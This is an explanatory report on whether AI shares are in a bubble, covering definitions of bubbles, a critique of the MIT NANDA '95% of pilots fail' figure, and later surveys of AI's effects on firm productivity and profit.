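# Are AI shares in a bubble? What unprofitable pilots and concentrated stock returns do and do not show

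## What is being claimed, and what makes a price a bubble?

The AI boom in the stock market dates from late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Investors have since bid up the shares of companies that make AI chips, rent out computing power or build AI models, and some of the largest have spent enormous sums on expansion. Landoni and Wang (2025), in *AI Bubble*, an analysis that the two finance professors updated in October 2026, put the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at about $411 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $745 billion. (Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and some of this total has nothing to do with AI.)

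Economists, fund managers and the people who run AI companies disagree about whether the companies' shares are worth their price. People who predict an imminent crash often point out that most companies that try AI cannot show a profit from it, and that a handful of firms account for most of the stock market's gains. Neither fact is a comparison of a share's price with its worth, so each needs several more steps of argument to support the claim that AI shares are in a bubble.

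### Shares, indexes and what a company is worth

A share is a fraction of the ownership of a company. Its holder is entitled to the same fraction of any cash the company pays out to its owners, and can sell the share. Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares, so a company with 1 billion shares at $50 each has a market capitalisation of $50 billion. Profit is what remains of a year's sales after costs. If this company makes a profit of $2.5 billion a year, its price-earnings ratio is 20, meaning that buyers pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. Analysts calculate the ratio from either past or forecast profit, and the two results can differ widely for a fast-growing company.

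The Standard and Poor's 500, "the index" from here on, tracks the shares of large US companies and weights them by market capitalisation. A smaller index of the same kind might hold three companies worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion. A 10% rise in the largest would lift this smaller index by 6%, and a 10% rise in the smallest would lift it by 1%. If all three rose by 10%, the largest would still produce 60% of the gain, although investors had treated all three alike.

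Fundamental value is what an asset's expected future cash payments are worth today, after discounting for time and risk. A buyer who requires a return of 8% a year will pay $92.59 for $100 due in a year, because $92.59 grows to $100 at that rate. A riskier payment calls for a higher required return and so has a lower value today. For a share the payments have no fixed end. If they grow at a steady rate, the endless sum reduces to a short formula:

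F = D / (r − g)

Here D is next year's payment, r the required return and g the growth rate. If a share will pay $4 next year, its payments grow at 4% a year and the required return is 8%, its fundamental value is $100, and it is overvalued at any higher price.

### The two arguments and their missing steps

The pilot argument runs like this:

1. Few company pilots of AI (limited trials before full use) make a measurable profit. The usual figure is that 95% do not.
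2. So AI is worth little.
3. So the shares of AI companies will soon collapse.

The concentration argument is shorter:

1. A few AI firms drive the index.
2. So the market is a bubble.

A pilot without a measurable profit may mean that the tool is useless, but managers may also have chosen the wrong task, stopped too early or never measured the gain. The firms that run pilots are adopters, which use AI in their own business, while the shares in dispute are mostly those of suppliers, which sell the chips, computing, models or software. A supplier earns revenue when an adopter pays, whether or not the adopter ever recovers the money. Disappointing pilots can eventually hurt suppliers, because adopters will not keep paying indefinitely for tools that bring no benefit, but the harm comes through cancelled renewals and smaller orders, which take time.

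Bad prospects for suppliers would not make their shares overvalued if investors had already lowered the price to reflect them. A claim that the shares will fall "soon" also needs a premise about what will change investors' minds and when.

The concentration argument lacks the premise that the leading firms' prices have risen more than their expected cash payments justify. If their profits grew as fast as their prices, these firms could produce most of the index's gains without being overvalued. To show that overvalued shares are in a bubble, the argument also needs an explanation of why people buy at such prices.

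In *The stock market is barrelling toward a ‘show me the money’ moment*, a popular account, Edwards (2025) compared the world's assets to an upside-down pyramid teetering on its point. US shares, about 60% of the value of all shares worldwide, form the wide top. Seven technology companies, which had produced roughly three quarters of the index's gains since October 2022, hold them up. About ten much smaller, largely unprofitable AI companies, which the seven fund and depend on, form the point. Edwards concluded that if AI does not bring in the revenue the big companies expect, the fall in share prices will probably be severe. This claim is about how far the damage would spread, and it could be true even if shares are fairly priced today.

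### Rival definitions of a bubble

In everyday talk, a bubble is any steep rise in prices. Economists use the word more narrowly, but they have not agreed on one definition. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists six, three of which matter most for the argument over AI.

The theory of rational bubbles splits the price into a fundamental part and a bubble part:

P = F + B

The bubble part, B, pays no dividends. Someone who pays $20 on top of a fundamental value of $100 can earn a return on that $20 only if a later buyer pays more for it. If the required return, r, is 8%, buyers must expect B to reach $21.60 after one year and $23.33 after two. Today's B therefore equals the B that buyers expect next year, divided by 1 + r. (Wang and Chen give a more general form, with a discount that varies with the state of the economy.) B must grow faster if it might crash. If buyers see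 a 10% chance each year that B will vanish, it has to grow by 20% in every year that it survives, since a 90% chance of $24 is worth $21.60 on average.

This theory doesn't require foolish buyers, because each one gets a fair return on average for the risk of being the last. But the bubble cannot have a known end. If everyone knew that B would vanish on 1 June, nobody would pay for it on 31 May, so nobody would pay for it on 30 May either, and so on back to the start. When B grows at 8% and the fundamental part at 4%, the price drifts further from the dividends for as long as the bubble lasts, and researchers can look for that growing gap.

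Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, set a harder standard. *Does Accounting Information Identify Bubbles for Fama?* (Arif and Sul, 2023) quotes his definition of a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Because the decline must be predictable, a price that rose a long way and then crashed qualifies only if somebody could have known beforehand that it would crash, using a method that also works in other cases. Asked in a 2013 radio interview what would prove that bubbles exist, Fama wanted evidence that "you can predict when these things turn in some reliable way".

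A steep rise alone does not meet that standard. Arif and Sul examined 240 episodes in 49 countries between 1992 and 2020 in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the national market by at least 100 percentage points. In 114 of them, a little under half, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Like Fama, Arif and Sul found that a steep rise alone did not predict low returns. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You first replied to Fama in 2019 that a steep rise has predictive value when combined with other signs, including volatile prices, heavy trading and an accelerating rise. Arif and Sul added heavy corporate investment, which went with more crashes and lower returns. So a bubble in Fama's sense may be detectable, but only as a higher probability of a crash at an unknown date.

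The behavioural account starts from disagreement among investors. Suppose half of them think a share is worth $120, the other half think $80, and the true value is $100. The pessimists could push the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. But short selling costs money, and the potential losses are unlimited because the price can keep rising. If the pessimists stay out of the market, the optimists own all the shares and the price settles near $120. Edward Miller described this mechanism in 1977. In 1978 Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that the price can rise above even the optimists' own estimate, because buyers also pay for the chance to sell later to someone more optimistic. In 2003 José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong explained the persistent disagreement by overconfidence. Each group trusts its own information too much, so which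 group is more optimistic keeps changing.

Two fund managers' experiences illustrate the constraint on pessimists. Landoni and Wang recall that Julian Robertson, who rightly saw a bubble in the technology shares of the late 1990s, closed his fund just before the bubble burst. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2007 collapse in subprime mortgages, bet against the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 and had wound down his fund by the time the bet became widely known.

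These definitions can give different answers about the same share. Suppose every buyer of a chip maker's shares expects too much of AI and plans to keep the shares for good. The price is above fundamental value, but nobody is counting on a later buyer. Fama would call this a bubble only if the fall were predictable. Joseph Stiglitz emphasized resale in 1990, describing a bubble as a price that is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow. A similar definition best fits the public argument: a bubble is overvaluation sustained by the expectation of selling to someone else at a higher price. Under this definition, shares can be too expensive because buyers are wrong about AI without being in a bubble.

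Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, turned a similar idea into a checklist. In Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, an unusually large number of investors who think prices are too high but likely to rise further, companies selling large amounts of new stock, and new investors putting money in.

### Why every test of overvaluation is also a test of a model

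All of these definitions except Fama's depend on fundamental value, which nobody can observe. Analysts have to estimate it from assumptions about growth and risk. The share that will pay $4 next year has a fundamental value of $100 if growth is 4% and the required return is 8%, so a price of $150 would be 50% too high. If growth is 6% instead, the value doubles to $200 and the same share is a bargain at $150. If growth stays at 4% but the required return is 9%, the value is only $80.

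Wang and Chen, following a 2014 paper by Fama, explain that any finding that a price is wrong tests both whether investors priced the share correctly and whether the analyst has the right model of what it should return. Economists call this the joint-test problem. When the price differs from the estimated value, either may be wrong. Wang and Chen measure the gap as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value, and they warn that a large gap proves nothing on its own, since the estimate may leave out real opportunities for growth.

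AI companies make the problem worse than usual because so much of their possible value lies in unlikely but enormous outcomes. In a conversation published in November 2026 as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman said it would not take a very high probability of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation. With invented numbers, a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion is worth $1 trillion before discounting. No past record can show whether the right probability is 5% or 0.5%, and the lower figure would cut that value to a tenth.

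Waiting to see what happens to a price does not fully settle whether it was a bubble, because a later crash may come from bad news that no one could have foreseen, and a later rise may come from luck. An analyst can state the assumptions, show how much the answer changes when they change, and look for evidence that does not rely on the same model.

### Four claims that people run together

"AI is a bubble" can mean at least four things: that gains are concentrated, that shares are overvalued, that the market is fragile, or that a collapse is near. Each can be true while the others are false.

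Concentration alone is the easiest case to picture. Suppose the largest company in the three-company index above earns 60% of the profits and makes up 60% of the value, all three companies trade at their fundamental value, and nobody has borrowed to buy their shares. The index depends heavily on one company but has no other problem.

An example of overvaluation alone would be an index of 500 equally sized companies, each trading at 30% above fundamental value, whose owners have no debts and stay enthusiastic for years. Landoni and Wang note a partly similar pattern in the real market of late 2025, when the index was, on some measures, even more expensive without the big technology companies than with them.

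Fragility is how far and how fast losses would spread if prices fell for whatever reason. An investor who borrows $80 to buy a fairly priced $100 share loses all their own money if the price drops by 20%. If many investors across many companies have done the same, a modest fall forces them all to sell at once, which makes the fall a large one. A market can be fragile in this way even though its prices may be right and no fall may be in sight. Finance professors disagree about how much fragility there is in AI, where chip suppliers have helped to finance their own customers. On the panel in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (October 2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford held that such financing increases fragility. Jonathan Parker of MIT replied that it keeps the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

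A collapse can also be near when shares are neither overvalued nor concentrated and few people have borrowed to buy them, as in a fairly priced market on the eve of an unforeseen war. The same can happen to a single company. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% at the opening on 12 November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal. The underlying business was still strong, according to Tangermann (2026) in *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*. When Huang returned on 23 November, the shares opened roughly 30% higher, according to Combs (2026) in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*. News about one person set off both moves, and neither is much evidence of whether the earlier price was too high.

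Confusing "overvalued" with "about to collapse" is probably the most costly mistake of this kind. Furman told Krugman that he had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the carmaker passed Ford and General Motors in market capitalisation while making fewer than 100,000 cars a year. The shares have since risen by about 2,000%, and would have to fall by more than 95% to return to the price he called a bubble.

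### Who says that AI is a bubble

The best-known statements come from people with a large stake in the answer. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked whether "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI" and answered, "My opinion is yes" (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Thinks We’re in an AI Bubble*). He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time (TMTPost, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment*). Both opinions can be true, because shares in an important technology can still be overpriced.

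Amazon founder Jeff Bezos agreed in October 2025 that AI was in a bubble, but he also predicted "gigantic" benefits (Paoli, 2025, *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*). He was distinguishing overvaluation from fragility. According to Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as 'good' kind of bubble*, a banking bubble like that of 2008 is simply bad, while an industrial one can leave useful inventions behind after many of its investors have lost their money.

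In November 2025 Huang, Nvidia's chief, denied that there was an AI bubble, saying "From our vantage point, we see something very different" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sells the chips used in the boom, so he sees the orders first and also has the most to lose from doubts about them. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects later remarks by other executives. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in April 2026 that there was no bubble, "at least for Amazon". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said it depended on whether the benefits spread beyond technology firms, which is close to the concern behind the argument from unprofitable pilots. By November 2026 Altman had turned to warning about fragility, because many hardware suppliers were planning around the same few buyers, as Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*.

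Investors and economists are also divided. In Bank of America's March 2026 survey of fund managers, 51% said AI shares were not in a bubble and 38% said they were, according to The Irish Times' *AI bubble fears cool but major IPO tests lie ahead* (2026). Lamont still said no in February 2026. One main reason, according to Fortune (2026), was that US companies had bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares in a year, whereas in a bubble they would be selling new ones. By June, when the rocket company SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, Lamont was sounding the alarm (Fortune, 2026). In the November conversation with Krugman, the economist Jared Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble", while Krugman and Furman would not commit themselves. Furman's savings were in a global share fund that included AI companies.

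## Where does the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail come from?

The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 26-page report dated July 2025. In it, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code), although businesses had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in it. Two of the four authors are academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team wrote the report for Project NANDA, a group with roots in the MIT Media Lab that develops protocols to help AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) find and work with one another.

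Most people know the claim from Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune newsletter published on 18 August whose headline was that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, more than twice the numbers in the original report. Four days later, Semafor's *AI fails to bring businesses returns, report says* (2025) described the 300 public AI projects that the researchers had reviewed as 300 organisations, 95% of which had seen no financial return.

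### How the researchers gathered their evidence

Between January and June 2025, the NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They kept the organisations anonymous and did not explain how they chose them. They also did not say which public initiatives they reviewed or how many they chose from, and nothing suggests that the sampling was random. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their troubles with AI may differ from those that declined, and could be either more experimental or more cautious in adopting it.

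The report defines success in two ways. In a note under its main chart, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives "remarked" that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit or both. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. The appendix also says the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot.

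Neither definition separates organisations that gained something from those that gained nothing. Under the first definition, a tool that earns slightly more than it costs fails because the gain is not marked, while a tool that makes staff much faster succeeds even if it adds nothing to profit. The 5% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of the share of organisations that made money.

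Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short a period for complex systems and may understate success. Fieldwork ended in June 2025, so only pilots that had finished by December 2024 could have had six months of results. They also report that companies with yearly revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the best mid-sized companies took about 90 days. A large company on an ordinary schedule could therefore count as a failure merely because it had not finished.

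### One number, several claims

The paragraph with the claim about zero return also contains a different one: "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value." The researchers later write that 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production (regular use in the business), and that 5% of enterprises have AI tools built into their workflows at scale.

These claims mean different things. Suppose a company pilots ten AI tools, and only one reaches production, where it earns $200,000 a year. The company is not among the 95% of organisations with zero return, but all ten of its pilots are among the 95% that are not extracting millions. And 10% of its tools reached production, twice the reported 5%.

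The researchers' interview script included a question about whether the organisation had seen a measurable return from any use of generative AI. The answers could have settled the matter, but the researchers printed only the question, in the appendix.

### Most of the "failures" never ran a pilot

The only data in the report that resemble the 95% are in a chart of how far organisations got with general-purpose and task-specific tools. General-purpose tools are chatbots such as ChatGPT. Task-specific tools are systems that a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts.

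| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Of every 100 organisations in the second row, 40 never looked into a task-specific tool, 40 looked but did not try one, and 20 ran a pilot, of which 5 succeeded. The "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" that the researchers report below the chart therefore combines 15 organisations whose pilots had not succeeded with 80 that had no pilot. Wiblin (2026), in a video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared this to finding that 95% of a dating app's users have failing marriages when 80% have never been on a date.

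Among organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, 5 out of 20, or 25%, succeeded. Challapally and colleagues calculate the rate for chatbots the same way, reporting that about 83% of pilots led to implementation (the rounded figures in the chart give 80%). But for task-specific tools they divide by all organisations, including those that ran no pilot. The fair comparison is 25% with 80%, which still puts task-specific tools well behind chatbots.

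Even this reading is open to some doubt. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected that the chart has no explanation of what each percentage is a share of. According to the executive summary, 60% of organisations evaluated such tools, 20% reached a pilot and 5% reached production, which is consistent with each figure being a share of the whole sample. If the 5% were a share of pilots instead, only one organisation in 100 would have had a working tool.

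The corrected figure is also very uncertain. The percentages seem to rest on the 52 interviews, and 5% of 52 is two or three organisations. If three of the 52 succeeded, and the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 1% to 16%. About ten of the 52 would have run pilots, and for three successes out of ten the interval is 7% to 65%. The researchers mention calculating confidence intervals "where applicable" but give none for the headline figure.

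The success rate of a quarter is also a share of organisations rather than of individual pilots. A company that tried ten tools and kept one may count as a success, so the failure rate of individual pilots could well be above 75%. Wiblin's summary that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit" overstates their success, since a marked rise in productivity was enough to qualify.

### The critics and MIT's reply

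Kevin Werbach (2025), a professor of business ethics at the Wharton School, published the best-known criticism within days, in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*. Werbach requested the report through a form on NANDA's website, received nothing, and found a copy in someone else's LinkedIn post. After several readings, Werbach still could not work out where the 95% came from. The closest match was the 5% figure for custom tools, but that covers far less than all uses of AI, and a tool that did not succeed did not necessarily have zero return. The researchers describe the chart's figures as "directionally accurate", which is a strange defence for a number as specific as 95%. Werbach called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report, but added that failing to prove that most AI projects fail does not prove that they succeed.

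Other critics questioned the researchers' interest in the result. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools do not remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works. They recommend agents with lasting memory, connected through protocols such as NANDA, and warn buyers that they have little time left to choose. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, and the report had no conflict-of-interest statement. Raynovich wondered whether the whole report was covert marketing. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, saw the same incentive but no indication that anyone had skewed the results.

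The diagnosis fits the authors' product better than it fits their survey. In the survey, the most common obstacle to expanding pilots was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by the quality of the models' output. Yet the executive summary plays down model quality as a cause. The authors' interest in their product is a good reason to want the data behind the numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

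The two MIT academics who co-wrote the report did not answer written questions about their method. Tod Machover, faculty director of MIT's Media Lab, called it "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" that the group had posted briefly to invite comment. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and that, as far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted the work for peer review. Saying "MIT found" therefore overstates the authority behind the 95% figure, though the lack of peer review does not by itself make the figure wrong.

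### What the study found in AI's favour

Two in five organisations had successfully implemented a general-purpose chatbot, compared with one in twenty for a task-specific tool. Challapally and colleagues discount the chatbot result, arguing that chatbots mainly raise individual productivity rather than profit, even though they counted productivity as success for task-specific tools. They may be right about chatbots, since time saved does not always increase profit, but they offer no measurements to support the claim.

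Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed reported regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Fortune (2025) covered this "shadow AI economy" the day after its story about failing pilots. The chart in the report gives the figure as 90% of *employees*, which is a much stronger claim and is hard to reconcile with a later passage that puts personal use of AI tools at just over 40% of knowledge workers.

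A company's AI tool can fail while its employees find another one useful. One corporate lawyer who was interviewed worked at a firm that had spent $50,000 on a specialised system for analysing contracts. The lawyer found its summaries rigid and kept drafting with ChatGPT, which cost about $20 a month, but would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts because it did not retain clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

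The most successful organisations reported cutting $2 million to $10 million a year from what they paid outside firms for customer service and document processing, and others reported spending 30% less on creative agencies. These savings came from the back office, but executives asked to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending gave at least half to sales and marketing, where results are easier to show to a board.

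The report found that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. Companies have probably taken this finding more seriously than any other, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If both figures are success rates, the overall rate must be at least a third, not 5% or even 25%. The figures may instead be shares of all deployments. A table in the report labels them as percentages of deployments, and there they add up to 99%, as shares of a total would. The researchers also acknowledge that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind companies had started, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

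Bought tools look better on either reading. Challapally and colleagues observed that companies attempted far more in-house projects, so if bought tools still made up two thirds of deployments, their advantage was greater than two to one. But the researchers also point out that companies that buy tools may be better at managing such projects.

### Did the report cause the August 2025 fall in AI shares?

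AI shares fell the day after Estrada's newsletter, and many journalists linked the two. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote that the report appeared to have helped trigger the selling. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, described the report as "credited with wiping a trillion dollars" from the value of AI shares.

On Tuesday 19 August the index fell 0.6% and the Nasdaq composite, which has a larger proportion of technology shares, fell 1.5%, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street falls further from its records*. The data-analysis company Palantir fell 9.4%. Nvidia fell 3.5% and weighed on the market more than any other company that day. Its market capitalisation was about $4 trillion, so the fall was worth around $140 billion, or about a seventh of a trillion dollars.

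Both shares dropped sharply again on Wednesday morning, but Nvidia closed down only 0.1% and Palantir 1.1%, according to Marshall Independent's *Wall Street steadies* (2025). WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 8/26/2025* (2025) reports the index at 6,465.94 a week after the fall, slightly above its level the day before the fall. A year after the fall, it stood at 7,707.98, about 20% higher than on the day of the fall, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026).

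The timing only weakly supports the idea that the report set off the fall. Raynovich saw his LinkedIn feed fill up with posts about the 95% figure on Sunday, and Estrada's newsletter came out before trading began on Monday. Traders who thought the report important had all of Monday to sell, yet the index barely moved that day, as Choe (2025) noted in *Home Depot leads Dow higher as Wall Street holds steady*. Still, news can take a day to spread, and a flat index can hide movements in individual shares.

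Investors also had plenty of other news to react to:

- Sam Altman's remark that investors were overexcited about AI had appeared late the week before. Kahn took it to be about privately held start-ups and thought that traders had read only the headlines.
- The short seller Andrew Left had renewed a public bet against Palantir, the largest faller in the index. Smith (2025), in *AI anxiety has sent markets into a tizzy*, linked its drop to this.
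- Meta was splitting up its AI division and considering the use of other companies' models, as Nusca (2025), in *Just don’t call it an AI bubble*, reported.
- Chinese regulators were telling companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, according to Kahn.
- Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was due to give a speech on Friday that could change expectations about interest rates. Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) listed this among the pressures on the market, along with the season and a long rally.

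Associated Press' report on Tuesday's trading did not mention the MIT study. It cited complaints that prices had risen too far since April, and Palantir had begun the day up 130% for the year. On Wednesday the agency mentioned the study as "one possible contributor" suggested by Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS, but said high prices might be the larger factor. On Thursday the index fell for the fifth day in a row, and Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 8/21/2025* (2025) attributed this to weak profits at Walmart and fading hopes of lower interest rates. The big technology shares held up better that day.

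Kahn also noted that earlier surveys had been about as gloomy without hurting share prices. In a 2023 survey, for example, the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Kahn concluded that investors in August 2025 were looking for reasons to sell. The report probably gave some of them one, but so much else happened in the same few days that daily prices cannot show how much of the 3.5% fall it caused.

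### What the figure can support

*The GenAI Divide* is fair evidence that, in early 2025, task-specific AI tools were hard to get into regular use and chatbots were spreading much faster. Many of the interviewees described the same pattern in detail. The 5% figure is a very weak measure of how often task-specific tools succeed. It is the share of a small, self-selected group of organisations in which somebody credited such a tool with a marked and lasting benefit.

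The study doesn't provide a reliable failure rate for pilots or a count of organisations that earned nothing from AI. It is also old for this field, since the pilots with six months of results had ended by December 2024 and used models far less capable than those on sale in December 2026. Larger surveys with published answers about profit would be a better guide to whether adopters now make money from AI.

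## What do larger and later studies find about profits from using AI?

Since the NANDA report, researchers have asked thousands of companies similar questions. Most companies that use AI still do not report higher profits from it. A sizeable minority report some gain, but few report a large one. The exact percentages depend heavily on the question asked, and some of the best studies measure productivity (output per worker) instead of profit.

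### What executives report about productivity

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI in some form, but 89% reported that it had had no effect on their productivity, defined as the volume of sales per employee, over the previous three years.

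The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. The researchers counted a large change as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and no change as zero. By this method, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years. That average includes firms that did not use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect, about 16% of the firms that used AI reported one, and the average gain across all firms that used AI was about 0.4%.

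The sample is much better than NANDA's. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and do not pay them, and their answers about sales and jobs have tracked official statistics for ten years. But the scale is crude, so an executive whose firm gained 0.5% had to choose between "no impact" and an answer that counted as 2.5%. Sales per employee also misses some sources of profit. A firm that uses AI to cut its payments to outside agencies, as the most successful organisations in the NANDA report did, increases its profit without selling more per employee.

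The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the following three years, and those in the US expected about 2.3%.

According to Heaton's *Half a per cent in three years* (2026), the Bank of England reported in November 2026 that firms in its regular panel put the gain from AI at about 0.5% over three years. That is up from an average of less than 0.3% in the panel's earlier answers, which Yotzov and colleagues used for Britain. Heaton gives the example of a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago and now handles one more because of AI.

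In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions. They traced the productivity gains mostly to innovation and stronger demand. But they found a "productivity paradox", which they think probably reflects a delay before the gains reach revenue.

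### What surveys by consultancies find about profit

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations in May and June 2026 and asked directly about profit. Of these, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit (profit before interest and tax) to AI. Only about 6% attributed 5% or more of it to AI and also called AI's effect significant.

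These are opinions that nobody checked against company accounts. More than a third of the respondents McKinsey classified by organisation size worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, so the survey gives large companies far more weight than a count of all businesses would.

Some respondents who saw no effect on total profit still reported savings in particular departments. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, about 40% said it had cut costs there, usually by 10% or less.

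McKinsey sells advice on introducing AI, and its explanation of the results gives companies a reason to buy more of that advice. Nearly three quarters of the 6% it calls "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues treat this as a lesson for other companies. But the group has only 92 respondents, and successful companies may simply have more money and better managers for such projects. High performers were also twice as likely to have a set process for measuring what AI achieves, so they may be finding gains that other companies overlook.

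Other advisory firms are gloomier. In September 2026, The Information's *Businesses Still Don’t See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says* reported that an executive at the consulting firm EY said businesses were still not seeing substantial revenue gains or cost reductions, but had not met a client who wanted to slow down spending. In October, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reported the research firm's finding that just 3% of organisations said they had reached their goals for productivity and savings. All these firms benefit if executives believe both that AI is valuable and that they need help with it, which is a reason to trust the firms' counts more than their explanations.

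### Results in AI's favour

The strongest result for AI at the level of whole firms comes from a Bank for International Settlements study of over 12,000 companies in Europe and the United States. According to a report for the bank HSBC by the economics consultancy Cebr (2026), the study's main finding is that revenue per employee rises by around 4% when a firm adopts AI, with no sign of short-term job losses.

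This is about ten times the average gain that executives at AI-using firms reported to Yotzov and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that executives miss real gains. Sales per employee can easily change by 4% in a year for other reasons, and few of them could say how much of a change came from AI.

The 4% may also reflect advantages that adopters already had. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that British firms that were good at setting targets were also more likely to adopt it, and that good management was more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Researchers can try to correct for such differences, but the reliability of the 4% depends on how well they do so.

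Among businesses using AI in a 2025 British government survey, 75% said it had improved their workforce's productivity, but 77% had not seen a measurable rise in revenue, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. Economics Online's *The productivity paradox* notes that only 12% reported higher revenue. More than 12% may have profited from AI, though, because a business can profit without selling more if its costs fall.

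Experiments on single tasks give the clearest positive results. Yotzov and colleagues cite earlier research that found large gains among customer-support staff at a software firm. They also cite a randomised trial by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which access to ChatGPT made people more productive at writing assignments. Noy and Zhang assigned access at random, so better management cannot explain that result.

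### Why the answers differ

The share of people or firms that "benefit from AI" ranges from 80% to 3%, depending on the test.

| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me more productive | 80% | People who use AI at work, mid-2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| AI has improved our workforce's productivity | 75% | UK businesses using AI, 2025 | Technopolis Group |
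| AI has added something to operating profit | 37% | Staff at all levels, mid-2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| AI has raised our revenue | 12% | UK businesses using AI, 2025 | Economics Online |
| AI has changed our sales per employee | 11% | Firms with and without AI, around the end of 2025 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| AI brings at least 5% of operating profit and has a significant effect | 6% | Staff at all levels, mid-2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
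| We have met our goals for productivity and savings from AI | 3% | Organisations, reported October 2026 | Moore |

A company that aimed to save $10 million and saved $6 million would fall outside the 3%, so that figure isn't evidence that the other 97% of organisations gained nothing. The 80% counts individuals' impressions of their own work rather than the companies that gained.

AI improves productivity more on individual tasks than across whole firms, largely because employees use it for little of their working time. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI makes people 30% more productive during those hours, their weekly output rises by a little over 1%. The firm gains less than that if staff spend the saved time on something that brings in no money.

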